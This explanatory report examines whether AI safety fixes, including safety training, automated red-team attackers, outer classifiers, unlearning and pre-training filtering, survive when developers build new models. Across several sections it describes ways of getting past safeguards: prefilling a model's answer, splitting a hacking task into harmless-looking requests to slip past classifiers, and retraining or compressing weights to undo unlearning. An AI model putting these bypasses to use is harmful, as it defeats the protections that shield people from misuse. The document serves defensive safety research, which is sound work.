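How much retesting a new model needs depends partly on where its developer put each old fix. A fix in the weights disappears when the developer trains a new base model, while a fix outside them can stay in place. In either case, the developer can usually reuse something:

| Where the fix sits | What the developer can reuse | What it has to do again |
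|---|---|---|
| Examples in the safety training | The examples | Train the new model on them |
| Training against an automated attacker | The attacker | Attack the new model and train it to resist |
| A classifier outside the model | The classifier | Test it with the new model and update it if necessary |
| Unlearning after training | The method | Remove the knowledge from the new weights |
| Filtering before pre-training | The filter | Filter any new data |

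### Examples in the safety training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that when two models have the same pre-training data and safety training, many of the jailbreaks that work on one also work on the other, but far from all do.

Chang and colleagues started with 25 sets of pre-training data. For each set, another group had released three models with 1 billion weights, which differed only in the random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to all 150 resulting models, collected 20 responses to each prompt, and used a classifier to measure how often each model failed to refuse.

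If two models have the same weaknesses, their non-refusal rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. With only 20 responses per prompt, however, chance would lower the correlation even between identical models. The researchers therefore divided the observed correlation, r, by

√(ρ_a ρ_b),

where ρ_a and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's rates are between separate halves of its own responses. For example, if r is 0.76 and both models have a consistency of 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

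| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Success of one model's strongest jailbreaks on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A reliable jailbreak is a prompt that the model fails to refuse at least 90% of the time. The strongest jailbreaks are the 10% of prompts that work best on the first model. Repeating the pre-training changed the models' weaknesses much more than reordering the post-training examples did. Repeating it with different data changed them only slightly more.

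Old jailbreaks are still a good guide to a new model, though not a complete one. The strongest lost only about 7% of their effect. But if two runs on the same data have equally many reliable jailbreaks, about 39% of those that are reliable on the new model were not reliable on the old one. The equivalent figure for two copies of one run is 25%, some of it due to sampling noise. The ranking of attacks changed more. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs of copies from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

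A developer cannot avoid this by reusing the seed. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run from its original seed, small differences in how the processors carried out the calculations produced a different model. The repeats had a correlation of only 0.844 with the original and with each other.

The choice of safety data did not explain the effect either. The researchers replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public collections and repeated the post-training on three base models. Sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation by 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old ones, so random differences between runs mattered about equally with both sets. This comparison does not measure how many jailbreaks the new examples blocked.

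Chance also affected how often a model failed overall. The pre-training data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, the particular pre-training run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%, though all three estimates are rough. A new version can therefore be less safe than the old one even if its safety training is no worse. Frontier models fail much less often than these small ones, so their failure rates may vary less.

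The classifier missed many refusals, so it put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, compared with a corrected estimate of 27.8%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same run were again more alike. A more serious limitation is that the largest models had only 1 billion weights. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning, so the results may not fully apply to a model such as Claude or GPT.

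### Training against an automated attacker

Examples collected from an old model will miss some of the new model's weaknesses, but an automated attacker can search for those weaknesses directly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, such as a prompt injection. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still completing their original task, so they could not succeed by doing nothing.

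In scenarios it wasn't trained on, OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI has used earlier versions of the attacker to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3, and used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. An early version discovered a new kind of prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability or rise in unnecessary refusals.

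OpenAI tested Astra against attackers held out of its training, and the results suggest that this training also helps against attacks from others. Astra refused most of the held-out attackers' fixed jailbreaks and did better than earlier models when the attackers adapted to its answers.

The improvement seems to shrink as the attacks become less like those in training. On OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect prompt injection, which use GPT-Red, the failure rate fell about 18-fold from Sol to Astra, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, the estimated attack success rate with 15 attempts per scenario fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Counting 15 attempts together probably explains little of the difference, because if the attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would still have fallen only about 3.5-fold, from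 about 2.1% to 0.6%. Astra ran with safeguards enabled in Gray Swan's test, so the model alone may have improved less.

A fix developed against one attacker can miss the kinds of attack that attacker is bad at. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is weak at multi-turn attacks and has limited reach with images. In OpenAI's separate image tests, Astra generally did better than Sol and showed no statistically significant regression, so there is no sign yet that images have become an easy way around Astra's refusals. GPT-Red's limits are still a reason to use more than one attacker.

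This kind of fix survives a change of model because the developer keeps the attacker and reuses it. But OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, an amount few other developers could afford.

### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier has its own weights, so retraining the main model does not change it. Anthropic uses a two-stage system to protect its Fable models against misuse for hacking. A probe first reads the model's activations and flags any exchange that seems to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block them.

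To test this system, Anthropic uses another AI model, with its refusals removed, as an attacker. The attacker tries to get help with a hacking task and may call the protected model up to 400 times. It can tell when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic test then checks whether it achieved its goal. Anthropic ran the whole procedure eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

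Fable 5.1's own refusals had become weaker between those two releases, so the outer layer held up better than the model's training. The comparison is inexact because the weaker refusals mostly concerned other subjects, such as drugs. Results from outside testers are consistent with it. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two.

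Anthropic did change the old system, such as by revising its rules to allow searches for weaknesses in source code. The probe may also have needed retraining, because it reads activations, which change when the weights do. A classifier that reads only text should be easier to carry over to a new model.

Even a text classifier can fall behind the model it protects. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems. If a new model can read an encoding or language that its classifier cannot, harmful requests in that form could get past the classifier. The same kind of mismatch once let Zulu requests past GPT-4's refusals. A developer could reduce this risk by training the classifier on the new model's languages and formats before release.

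Some attacks give the classifier nothing harmful to detect. Trajectory Labs' testers split a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of ten sessions they eventually obtained an exploit with help from a second, less capable model. Fable 5.1 was never given the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results on their own, so using Fable 5.1 this way may give an attacker little advantage.

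The main drawback of classifiers is that they can block too much. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, including legitimate ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the classifiers sent fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects to another model. It also reports that an outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and got no help with single harmful requests about hacking.

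### Removing the knowledge

Refusals and classifiers leave the model able to do harm. A developer can instead try to remove the knowledge required for a harmful answer. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it can no longer use certain information, while filtering removes the relevant text from the pre-training data before training begins.

Unlearning has often proved reversible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can undo the effects of existing unlearning methods within a few hundred steps, and often fewer. Researchers have also reversed unlearning by compressing a model so that each weight is stored less precisely. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and compression rounds both values to 0.3, the change disappears.

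O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models to know less about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and measured this with harmless questions on related topics. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version used a classifier on the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those that seemed harmless. This filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

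The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one that had undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text after training. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the filtered models learned nothing that helped them with the biology questions.

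The filtered models also resisted a deliberate attack. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much training as the post-training methods could withstand. This makes sense if unlearning hides knowledge that a little training can recover, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model that knowledge from scratch.

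Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models made good use of a passage that contained the answer, whereas circuit breaking made such passages harder for a model to use. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attack that both retrained it and supplied the passage. A filtered model with a web search tool could find some of the missing information itself, so adding such a tool to a new version could reopen the failure without any change to the weights.

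A developer can apply the same filter to the next model's data, but the fix depends on filtering everything the model learns from. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks before publishing the weights. But K3.1 Pro was made by training the earlier Kimi K3 much further, so the filtering came too late to affect what K3 had already learned.

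*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's figures for a test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%. Filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. Much of the remaining increase probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

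Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals could be bypassed, which left its harmful abilities available. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model helped with 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the start of its answer. The same type of attack had worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro six months earlier.

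Filtering suits failures that depend on specialised facts. It can do much less about flattery or cheating on tests, because a model needs no dangerous knowledge for either.

### Do fixes suppress a behaviour or build up over time?

Researchers who study tampering tend to think that most fixes suppress a behaviour but leave the underlying ability in place, so new conditions will bring the behaviour back. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". A little more training on a relevant task can then revive an ability that seemed to be gone.

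Much of the evidence fits this view. Models still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning has weakened their refusals, and ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking. Some fixes for reward hacking moved the cheating elsewhere instead of ending it. If the ability remains, any new input format, tool or training method could bring it out again, and a developer cannot test them all in advance.

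OpenAI is more optimistic. Its account of GPT-Red describes a "flywheel" in which current models find attacks that help make later models more robust. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described a similar process for OpenAI's browser agent, in which an automated attacker finds weaknesses so that the company can fix them before criminals use them. On this view, each discovered failure becomes training material, and the fixes accumulate and also work against related attacks.

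This view has good evidence too. GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each new OpenAI model, and Astra improved against attackers not used in its training. The language gap has also closed for several leading models on the best-known test. Chang and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreaks on one model usually work on another, so training against them should help even after the developer starts again from a new base model.

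OpenAI could answer the suppression argument by pointing out that its customers cannot freely retrain Astra and can change only what they send to it. A hidden ability does little harm if almost no input can bring it out, and each round of training reduces the number of inputs that can. The Wikipedia result is therefore much more worrying for a model with downloadable weights than for one that stays on its developer's computers.

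Someone who favours the suppression view could reply that developers train only against the attacks they have thought of. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) acknowledges that updates can easily neutralise fixed attacks, but its new attack succeeded 80.7% of the time on average against models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI could respond that it can now train against this attack too. That would be reasonable if each new attack were harder to find than the last, but less so if new abilities kept creating attacks that were easy to find.

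For models with downloadable weights, the suppression view has much stronger support. Apart from filtered pre-training data, every fix inside the weights has proved fairly easy to remove, and people can run the model without the safeguards outside the weights. For models available only through a developer's service, the evidence favours OpenAI's view, though much of it comes from OpenAI's own tests.

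### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The two views lead to different predictions about new kinds of attack. Suppose an old model fails on 20% of familiar attacks, and training reduces this to 1% in its successor. Researchers then invent a kind of attack that is new to both models, and the old model fails on 20% of those as well. The new model should also fail on about 20% if training only suppressed the behaviour in familiar conditions, but less often if fixes spread to unfamiliar ones.

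OpenAI's held-out attackers come close to such a test, but they vary who writes the attack more than the kind of attack. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became more resistant to harmful requests in text but less resistant to those with images, a newer kind of input. A fair test would also have to account for the newer model's greater ability, because it may follow a complicated attack that its predecessor could not understand.

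Open models allow a different test, in which researchers could train successive versions of one family on the same harmless data and count the training steps before each version loses half of its refusals. If fixes were becoming part of how the model works, the step count should rise from one version to the next. If the count stayed low while jailbreak scores improved, the newer models would have learned to resist more prompts without becoming harder to tamper with.

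Only a developer could run the most direct test, which is to train two copies of its next model, one with its examples of an old jailbreak and one without. If both copies resisted the jailbreak, the earlier fix would have spread into the rest of the training. If only the copy trained on the examples resisted, the developer would have to keep those examples in every future version. Both copies could start from the same base model, which would avoid repeating the expensive pre-training. Chang and colleagues found that two such copies normally fail on almost the same prompts, so a clear difference on the old jailbreak would probably not be due to chance.
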